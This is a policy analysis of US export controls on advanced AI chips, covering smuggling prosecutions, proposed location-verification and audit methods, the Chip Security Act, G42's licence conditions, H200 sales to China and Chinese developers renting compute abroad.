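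The Gatekeeper defendants worked from inside the United States, using buyers and paperwork that hid the Chinese customers. The Supermicro defendants allegedly had a greater advantage because a senior executive of the manufacturer could help get orders approved. Three weeks of the alleged Supermicro diversions were worth more than three times the Gatekeeper total.

On the day of the Gatekeeper announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China. This embarrassed prosecutors, who were describing the same chips as a threat to national security. The offence was exporting without a licence, so it still stood, but a defence lawyer could reasonably mention Trump's statement at sentencing.

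Court papers show the evidence that prosecutors expect to use, which may not include the tip that first led agents to a suspect. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors said that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hsu and Hao Global had funded the scheme. In the ALX Solutions case, prosecutors had the failed check in Singapore and messages about sending chips through Malaysia. Agents found the messages on the defendants' phones when they searched the company's California office. The Supermicro evidence includes encrypted messages and surveillance footage.

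In all three cases, agents could reach an office, a bank account or a person in the United States. They arrested Liaw and Sun in the country but could not arrest Chang. If two foreign brokers made a sale in a foreign currency, with no American employee involved, agents would have much less evidence and far fewer suspects within reach. Prosecutions are therefore a poor sample of smuggling, because they over-represent schemes run from the United States.

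Soon after the first Supermicro charges, American prosecutors brought another case, accusing two Americans and a Hong Kong resident of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, which it cited as proof that the checks worked. But catching some dishonest buyers is weak evidence that others don't pass. Company-1 was able to keep ordering from Supermicro during 2024 and 2025.

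Foreign prosecutors can fill part of the gap. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people who had allegedly helped forge documents for illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). They reportedly included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. Taiwanese investigators can search offices and question staff there without waiting for an American request, which matters because so many servers pass through Taiwan.

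### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on press reports and other incomplete evidence.

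The Supermicro allegations make the bottom of that range hard to defend for later years, because they describe a single network moving about 12,750 chips' worth of servers in three weeks of 2025. The allegations are much weaker evidence for the median, since a few networks of that size could account for most of the trade or only a small part of it.

The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the deals, and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Such records can expose particular sellers, and investigators can follow up a name much more easily than an estimate. The records are less useful for estimating totals, because several brokers may advertise the same servers, which inflates the count, and a private sale to a large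 laboratory may never appear.

If both figures are accurate and the transactions overlap, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would be half of the newspaper's minimum. That would suggest that either a few large suppliers dominate the market or the real total is well above the minimum.

### Ways to check

Prosecution usually comes too late to recover smuggled chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten export checks that they think the US government could put in place within about a year. Nine concern the sale and location of chips, and the tenth would audit how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer.

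| Method | Effectiveness rating | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Exporter, accredited auditor or BIS |
| Site visits | High | BIS or accredited auditor |
| Inspections by fixed video camera | Medium | BIS or accredited auditor |
| Video tours that an auditor directs | Medium | BIS or accredited auditor, with the data centre's staff |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | BIS or accredited auditor chooses the chip, and its owner sends it |
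| Location checks using signal delay | High | Chipmaker installs the system, and exporter or user runs the check |
| Stronger customer screening | Medium | Exporter, accredited auditor or screening service |
| Audits of customer screening | Medium | Accredited auditor, with BIS reviewing the results |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Accredited auditor, using declarations the seller collects |

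A "high" rating means that smugglers, shell companies and well-funded buyers with state links would all find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated buyer could evade a "medium" method, and a buyer with moderate resources could evade a "low" one. The ratings are based on judgement, not trials. The high rating for site visits seems too high given the Supermicro allegations, unless inspectors check more than labels and serial numbers.

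The United States has no system for accrediting these auditors. Building one would let private firms do work that BIS lacks the staff to do, but somebody would have to check the auditors too, especially if the exporters pay them.

Tracing documents is the cheapest way to start. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs, checking that the quantities and destinations agree. Certifiers do something similar for sustainable commodities. The method would catch careless sellers and some crude fraud, but it works badly when buyer and seller collude on a false story. It would also cover mainly direct sales, because a manufacturer is often not liable for what a reseller does.

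Inspectors need records of what should be at a site. The licence applications and export filings that BIS holds show what a company has received over time, but not what it has now. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips must keep them and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others. Inspectors would check serial numbers and confirm that the machines work. The strongest check is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret key built into it.

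Video costs less than sending an officer abroad. Fixed cameras can watch a server hall continuously, or an employee can carry a camera wherever the auditor asks. The main danger is fake video, now that software can generate a convincing scene in real time. To guard against this, an auditor can make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, and fixed cameras can be placed in view of one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses sealed cameras to watch nuclear material, but its early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Cameras in declared data centres would likewise miss chips kept elsewhere.

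Under random returns, owners would send chips to inspectors instead of having inspectors visit. BIS would keep a register of serial numbers and owners, draw a few numbers at random, and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. As with a random sample of servers during an inspection, a few requests would probably reveal large-scale diversion. If a fifth of a buyer's chips had gone to China, there would be only about a 1% chance (0.8^20) that 20 randomly chosen chips were all still available, even if the buyer owned tens of thousands.

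Removing a chip from a server is inconvenient, but data centre staff already do it. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year because of faults. The larger burden would fall on the embassies, which would need secure storage and people who can recognise a substitute chip. The proposed scheme would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

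To screen a customer before a sale, the exporter asks who owns and runs the buyer, where the chips will go and what they are for, then compares the answers with company registries and government blacklists. Software can search for hidden links to blacklisted firms much faster than a compliance officer can, but only if its database is complete. An auditor could later confirm that the exporter did this screening, and BIS could compare the screening reports with shipment records to find customers without a report. None of these checks would reveal that a buyer changed its plans after delivery. Comparing a buyer's declared use with its business is even weaker, because a front company can choose a business that needs a lot of computing.

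Avellar and Grunewald propose using delay measurements for routine monitoring, video where the results look odd, and site visits for the riskiest exports. That approach makes sense for an agency with a few dozen officers abroad. It also relies heavily on the delay measurements, which officials would use to decide where to look more closely.

### What a delayed signal reveals

The delay method uses the limited speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a short message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with its secret key, so that another machine cannot easily answer for it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a simple calculation for a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

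10 ms for the round trip ÷ 2 = 5 ms each way

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip must be within about 1,000 km of the landmark server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to handle the message. The delay therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance, which places the chip somewhere within a circle around the server.

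That is often enough. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. It could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which all lie within the circle. Using a second server in Bangkok would narrow the location to the overlap between two circles, but that area would still contain many buildings.

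A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km from the server, a range that includes Shenzhen, but a chip in Jakarta with a poor connection might reply just as slowly. An inspector could repeat the test, use a closer server or ask for a video tour. It is also harder to tell which country a chip is in near a border. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from China, so a test from a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back in about a millisecond.

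The method fails if the timing is wrong. Someone who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements, and unusual network routes could also cause errors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near risky locations and a register of where each chip should be. They estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. For comparison, $12.5 million is half of one percent of what Company-1 spent at Supermicro.

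The method would not detect a diversion on the way to a data centre, because chips cannot respond while they are in boxes. Regulators could require each chip to check in from its declared location within a set time of delivery. If thousands of chips from one order failed to check in, BIS would have a reason to visit, though a delayed power connection could also be the cause.

Developers have already built a basic version of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own for Blackwell chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*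 (2026). Customers choose whether to use the tool, and a company that has smuggled its chips presumably will not.

### The fight over mandatory checks

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the conversation. But the H100 prototype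 and Nvidia's own project, both public, make it hard to argue that the basic technique is impossible. It is more reasonable to doubt that it would work reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The reply is that a location check only has to report an answer and need not be able to switch a chip off. The design that Avellar and Grunewald describe would give the checking software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to study. A law could explicitly forbid remote shutdown, which would separate location checks from kill switches more clearly than supporters' assurances do.

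Chinese officials have similar fears and less reason to accept the reply. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). A Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips legally would have to accept hardware that American law requires to report its location. Beijing could discourage such purchases, and some buyers elsewhere might prefer a supplier that did not track them.

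Supporters doubt that buyers have good alternatives. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, cited an estimate by former official Chris McGuire that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, few data centres would give up Nvidia to avoid a location check. But the gap also makes smuggling more profitable, which would give buyers in China more reason to try to evade the checks.

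The bill's wording could allow a weak system. The Senate text gives the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification, and the House version limits this to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. According to MIT Technology Review's reading of the draft, companies might comply through facility inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength. An attestation is a company's signed statement about where its chips are, and the Supermicro case centres on false statements about the final user.

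The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require Commerce to consult specialists in firmware, cybersecurity and privacy and report to Congress within 210 days. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text five days later. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the text took language from the Chip Security Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) described new requirements for businesses to track their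 chips.

As of 9 December the House had not voted on the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements are much more likely to pass as part of it than they were on their own. The requirements would mainly affect future exports. Chipmakers could send a software update to many of the chips already abroad, but whoever holds the servers that allegedly passed through Company-1 has no reason to install it.

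## G42: licences with conditions as a way to monitor a partner

An exporter that wants a licence for AI chips has to tell BIS who will receive them, where they will go and what they are for. BIS can also attach conditions, such as regular reports or a ban on certain customers. A licensed buyer provides this sort of information in order to get the chips, whereas investigators worked for a year or more to get it about Megaspeed.

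BIS has tried this approach most prominently with G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The chip controls have covered the UAE since 2023, so suppliers needed a licence to sell G42 advanced chips even though its ultimate parent was not Chinese.

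### Giving up Chinese suppliers

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials feared G42 could pass US technology to China through its work with companies such as Huawei. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. He cited the company's dealings with blacklisted Chinese firms and the business links of its chief executive, Peng Xiao. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government.

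G42 had already begun to cut its ties with China. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, G42 said it had sold its investments in Chinese companies. The US government had not listed or fined G42, and the prospect of losing access to American chips seems to have been enough to prompt these changes.

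Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with commitments on trade, security and responsible AI. They consulted the American and Emirati governments when drawing it up, but neither government is a party. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London.

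This gave an American company a legal right to hold G42 to its promises, and Microsoft can see far more of what runs on its own cloud than a visiting BIS officer could. But Microsoft owns part of G42, so it profits when G42 grows. In July 2024, Republican committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership went further.

### The campus and its chips

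In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the US and UAE governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes it as the largest such facility planned outside the United States. G42 is building the first large part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American partners. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

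The licences came more slowly. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that earlier licences had let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s into the UAE, and that new ones covered the equivalent of 60,400 more. These figures measure computing power. One GB300, a newer Nvidia Blackwell chip, does the work of many A100s, so the number of chips an inspector would find is far lower than these figures.

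On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42, and gave the same permission to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Power supply gives a rough idea of how far that goes. Hancock reports that Humain and Nvidia plan to install around 27,000 chips using up to 84 megawatts:

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

35,000 chips × 3.1 kilowatts ≈ 109 megawatts

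The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At the same ratio, they could power about 64,000 chips, nearly twice G42's allowance. American companies using the site can bring in chips under their own permissions, so the difference is not necessarily suspicious. Officials can also use the ratio to check for missing chips, since a site that draws much less power than its declared chips would need may not have all of them.

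Public figures cover chip permissions much better than deliveries. The November 2025 announcement set a ceiling of 35,000 chips, but there is no public count of how many have reached Abu Dhabi.

### The known conditions

Export control law generally keeps licence details confidential, so outsiders have to piece the conditions together from announcements, company statements and press reports. When the Commerce Department announced the G42 and Humain approvals, it said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS would oversee, but did not publish them. Axios had reported in December 2024 that a licence for a data centre Microsoft runs in the UAE required the company to keep out staff of organisations headquartered in China, people from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List.

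The table combines commitments from these licences, the Microsoft agreement and the May 2025 deal, so not every row applies to every chip.

| Commitment | Who can check it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Chinese equipment | Microsoft, and US officials when they visit | Microsoft may go to arbitration, and BIS may refuse more chips |
| Protect buildings and networks | The data centre's operator, and BIS | BIS may suspend or revoke the licence |
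| Screen customers | G42 or the American operator, with BIS able to ask for records | BIS may impose a fine or revoke the licence |
| Keep out Chinese organisations and listed parties | The operator, from its access records | BIS may impose a fine or revoke the licence |
| Report to BIS | BIS, by comparing the reports with suppliers' records | A false report is itself a violation |
| Let American companies run the campus data centres | Both governments, from contracts and ownership | No published penalty, but Washington may hold back chips |

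BIS can change, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Breaking a licence condition violates the EAR even if no chip has moved, so a breach is easier to prove than diversion. A licence holder that fails to file a required report has broken the licence terms whatever its motive, whereas prosecutors in the Supermicro case have to show that the defendants agreed to send servers to China.

The condition on American operators depends least on trusting G42. An American company running the data centre has staff who can be questioned in the United States, and it could switch machines off if the US government ordered it to. Customer screening is weaker because the company that screens a customer usually earns money from it. A Chinese developer could also rent through a respectable-looking firm in a third country, and the operator and BIS might not notice.

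### Inventories twice a year

The validated end-user programme is BIS's more formal version of the same bargain. It began in 2007 for trusted buyers in China and India, and BIS extended it to data centres in autumn 2024. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, data centres can apply from any country where the advanced chips need a licence, except China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Once BIS approves a data centre, suppliers can ship it the agreed items without applying for a licence each time.

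Several agencies review the application. They look at the company's export record, its foreign business relationships, its plans for protecting the technology and any assurances from the host government. The company must agree to let US officials inspect the site. BIS then sends a letter that lists what the data centre may receive and on what terms. These terms can include a limit on the computing power the data centre provides to countries of concern.

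The data centre reports to BIS every six months. It must give its current inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how it is using the computing power, who its customers are, and what they use the computing power for. Companies that reexport chips to the data centre report separately on what they sent. If the suppliers report 10,000 chips and the data centre lists 9,200, BIS can see that 800 need explaining without a tip or a subpoena. In the Megaspeed case, BIS had to ask Nvidia for the suppliers' figures months after opening its investigation.

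Inspections matter because a dishonest data centre could still list chips it had sold. The programme reduces this risk by forbidding the data centre to move chips to another site unless BIS has approved that site too. The customer list would be especially valuable to BIS because export filings do not include one.

BIS had not publicly named any approved data centre when Nixon Peabody described the programme in October 2024. The reporting rules therefore show more about what BIS can demand than about what it has learned.

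### Chips without a licence

On 10 July 2026 BIS began letting G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, receive advanced chips without individual licences until 6 April 2027 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Emirati government agencies have the same access with no expiry date, as do Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI for their operations in the country. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. Humain also still needs one because the change does not cover Saudi Arabia.

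The entry for G42 sets no quantity limit, reporting schedule or inventory requirement, and lists no forbidden customers. The conditions on chips that G42 received under earlier licences should still apply, and it may keep its compliance systems for everything else. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have already built such systems to meet American requirements, and expects them to shape what Washington asks of others. But BIS no longer gets an application that it can refuse or amend before each large shipment.

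Some controls remain. Suppliers need a licence if the chips are for a party on the Entity List or a forbidden military use, and they must keep records for five years. A seller that knows of a violation cannot go ahead with the sale. BIS also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE. These controls mostly take effect after someone notices a problem, whereas a licence application lets officials ask questions before the sale.

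The new system also involves fewer officials. The departments of Defense, State and Energy review ordinary licence applications, while the commerce secretary decides on additions to the UAE list within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. A former Commerce official said there would no longer be room for debate within the administration (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42's licences had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and critics still object that its computing power could end up rented to Beijing (Mattone 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*).

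Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, takes the opposite view and calls some of the commentary inaccurate in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but a company that wants its approval renewed in April also has reason to behave well until then.

To keep that approval without a new application, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the deadline. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define this phrase, and Manus showed that a company can change its legal nationality much faster than its business. If G42 only registered a holding company in Delaware, its data centres, managers and records could stay in Abu Dhabi, and American investigators would gain little. Moving its headquarters and senior staff to the United States would let them subpoena many more documents and people.

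### Selling H200s to China

The conditions for China are far more detailed than anything BIS has published about G42. BIS published them in January in the Federal Register (2026), when it replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can read and write its working memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

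Nvidia's H200 passes easily, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. The rule therefore lets China buy chips about one generation behind the best that Nvidia was selling when BIS wrote it.

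Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. The laboratory may test a sample that it selects from each batch, and it cannot have a financial stake in the sale. The tests must take place in the United States, and the easier review applies only to exports from there. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through American territory on its way to China, so it appears in American export filings. The laboratory cannot establish what happens to the chips after export.

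The volume cap is meant to protect American buyers. For each product, the computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to these customers, it could send 400,000 to China. Because the cap counts all US shipments since launch, it is loosest for older chips that have already sold well. The exporter also has to certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

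Other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the security of the building and explain how the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. It must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before transferring the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application. The hardware licence gave BIS another way to restrict model weights while it was not enforcing its control-list entry for them. BIS deleted that entry in November 2026.

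BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. It can check the sales figures and laboratory results in the United States, but it depends heavily on the Chinese buyer for the rest. An American exporter cannot see who logs in to a Tencent data centre, so it has to pass on what Tencent tells it. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a label the company rejects. BIS can ask to visit, but the visit can happen only if the Chinese government allows it.

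### What China has bought

The first sales took months. In late February, David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had been delivered. In July, Kessler described exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

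The United States had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to receive up to 100,000 H200s each, but each had received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their combined total of about 20,000 is well below Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

Beijing was holding back the rest. Chinese officials wanted companies to keep the American hardware outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips, but told them they could ship it to Hong Kong. The January policy keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in places such as Malaysia, while US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong is therefore one of the few places where both governments might allow the same chip.

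Nvidia does not seem to expect a surge in sales to China. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data centre computing there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company may leave uncertain sales out of a forecast, so some chips could still ship.

How carefully BIS reviewed the approvals is disputed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed them up. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Conditions that look strict in the Federal Register do little if reviewers have no time to question applicants' answers. Kessler gave Congress a confidential list of the applications, and in November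 Congress released information about the approvals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that no further restrictions were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

### Whether conditions secure compliance

The companies cleared to buy advanced American chips in July 2026 included a unit of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker with a long history of breaking such promises. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. BIS suspended a denial order on condition that the company obeyed export rules and reported truthfully. ZTE then told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved, but most of them had received their full bonuses.

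BIS activated the denial order in April 2018, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations because it could not buy American parts. President Trump then intervened because he wanted a deal with China, and in July BIS lifted the order. In return, ZTE paid another $1 billion, set aside further money against future violations and accepted a compliance team chosen by BIS. The case supports both sides of the argument about conditions. Self-reporting failed because ZTE lied, but BIS could still impose a devastating penalty because the company depended on American components.

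G42 also needs a continuing supply of chips. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the full five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.6 million, and its owners will want newer ones every few years. Supporters of conditional sales argue that this need gives Washington lasting influence, and that a refusal would push the Gulf towards Huawei, whose data centres BIS could not inspect. The second argument is weaker than the first. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China, so the Gulf could not have replaced Nvidia with Huawei.

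Control over future purchases gives the US less power over chips that a buyer already has. BIS can revoke a licence, but the machines will keep running unless an American operator switches them off. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that BIS guidance would let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report themselves, but a company that has hidden its chips has little reason to do so.

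Washington also has to be willing to use its influence. The July rule praises the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and cutting off G42 would put both at risk. Senator Warren raised a more personal conflict of interest, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. This does not prove that the investment bought access to chips, but it gives G42 a reason to doubt that the administration would punish it for a breach.

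G42 is not publicly known to have breached its chip licences, but this is weak reassurance because the reports that might reveal a breach go to BIS in confidence. The better evidence that conditions work is still what G42 gave up in 2023 and 2024, when it was waiting for chips. The July 2026 rule gave G42 about nine months to buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it. BIS can stop further deliveries by letting the approval expire in April 2027, but the rule has no procedure for recovering the chips G42 has already installed.

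## Chinese developers renting chips in foreign data centres

Critics of G42's approval feared that the company would rent its computing power to Beijing. Data centre operators in Malaysia or Singapore could generally do that without an American licence until November 2026. A Chinese developer that could not lawfully receive H100 chips at home could rent a thousand in Johor, send its training data there, train a model remotely and download it. BIS did not consider this an export to the developer, because the chips stayed in Malaysia and the operator still owned them.

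### Why renting was lawful

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On this reading, the operator is selling a service, because the customer receives the results of calculations and the operator keeps the machine, which is the controlled item. BIS reasoned similarly that foreigners could use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

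In 2009 there were no AI chip controls for a cloud customer to get round. After BIS began restricting the chips in 2022, a Chinese company could, under the old opinions, use the same machine in Johor that it could not receive in Shenzhen. BIS warned in May 2025 that chips for training a Chinese company's model could need a licence if the supplier knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

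BIS could have narrowed the gap earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in May that BIS had the authority to attach conditions to chip exports that would limit what foreign data centres rent out, but had historically not used it. BIS had, however, put conditions on Microsoft's chips in the UAE, and its January policy on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. But BIS can attach conditions only to a licence, and selling H100s to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia did not require one.

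The Carnegie Endowment thinks officials probably judged that remote access did not yet pose an imminent threat. There is a reasonable case for that judgement, because the owner of a rented chip can cut the customer off, whereas US officials cannot recover a chip smuggled into China. But a developer needs the training cluster only until training ends. Once it has downloaded the model's weights, it keeps the model even if the owner closes its account.

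### Known rentals

CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case involving iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List. iFlytek used Nvidia A100s through cloud providers and rented access from third parties. Renting therefore helped the company get around both its Entity List restrictions and the chip controls.

Much larger companies have done the same. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Some companies renting out the chips are American. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as the largest customer of the cloud company Oracle, and said the two companies' biggest shared cluster is in Southeast Asia.

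Chinese companies probably rent chips inside the United States too, though the Carnegie Endowment found much less information about this. It suspects they prefer other countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home.

The think tank IFP estimates that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to computing power equal to about 1 million H100s (range 680,000 to 1.46 million), according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). IFP projects about 2.8 million by the end of 2027. BIS gave no figure of its own.

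If IFP is roughly right, renting gives Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does. Its central estimate is about seven times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024. The comparison is loose because IFP estimates the capacity available at a given time, while the smuggling estimate covers a single year's arrivals. Even the bottom of IFP's range is far above the roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

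ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives an estimate with a wide range, and treats that uncertainty as a reason to act. It argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented computing without seeing into cloud providers' operations, and that the providers should have to identify their customers.

### Attempts to identify the customers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The idea came from an executive order of 19 January 2021 about foreign hackers using American servers.

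The proposal does not seem to have become a binding rule. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* still described stronger customer checks as something that new legislation would require. The proposal would also have missed many of the rentals in Southeast Asia, because a Malaysian-owned operator would have had to comply only if it resold an American provider's service.

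The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then require a licence for remote access to chips even if they were in the United States.

Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that cloud providers would need to verify customers and document individual transactions more thoroughly under the bill. Four senators, two from each party, have put forward a Senate version. As of early December, the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

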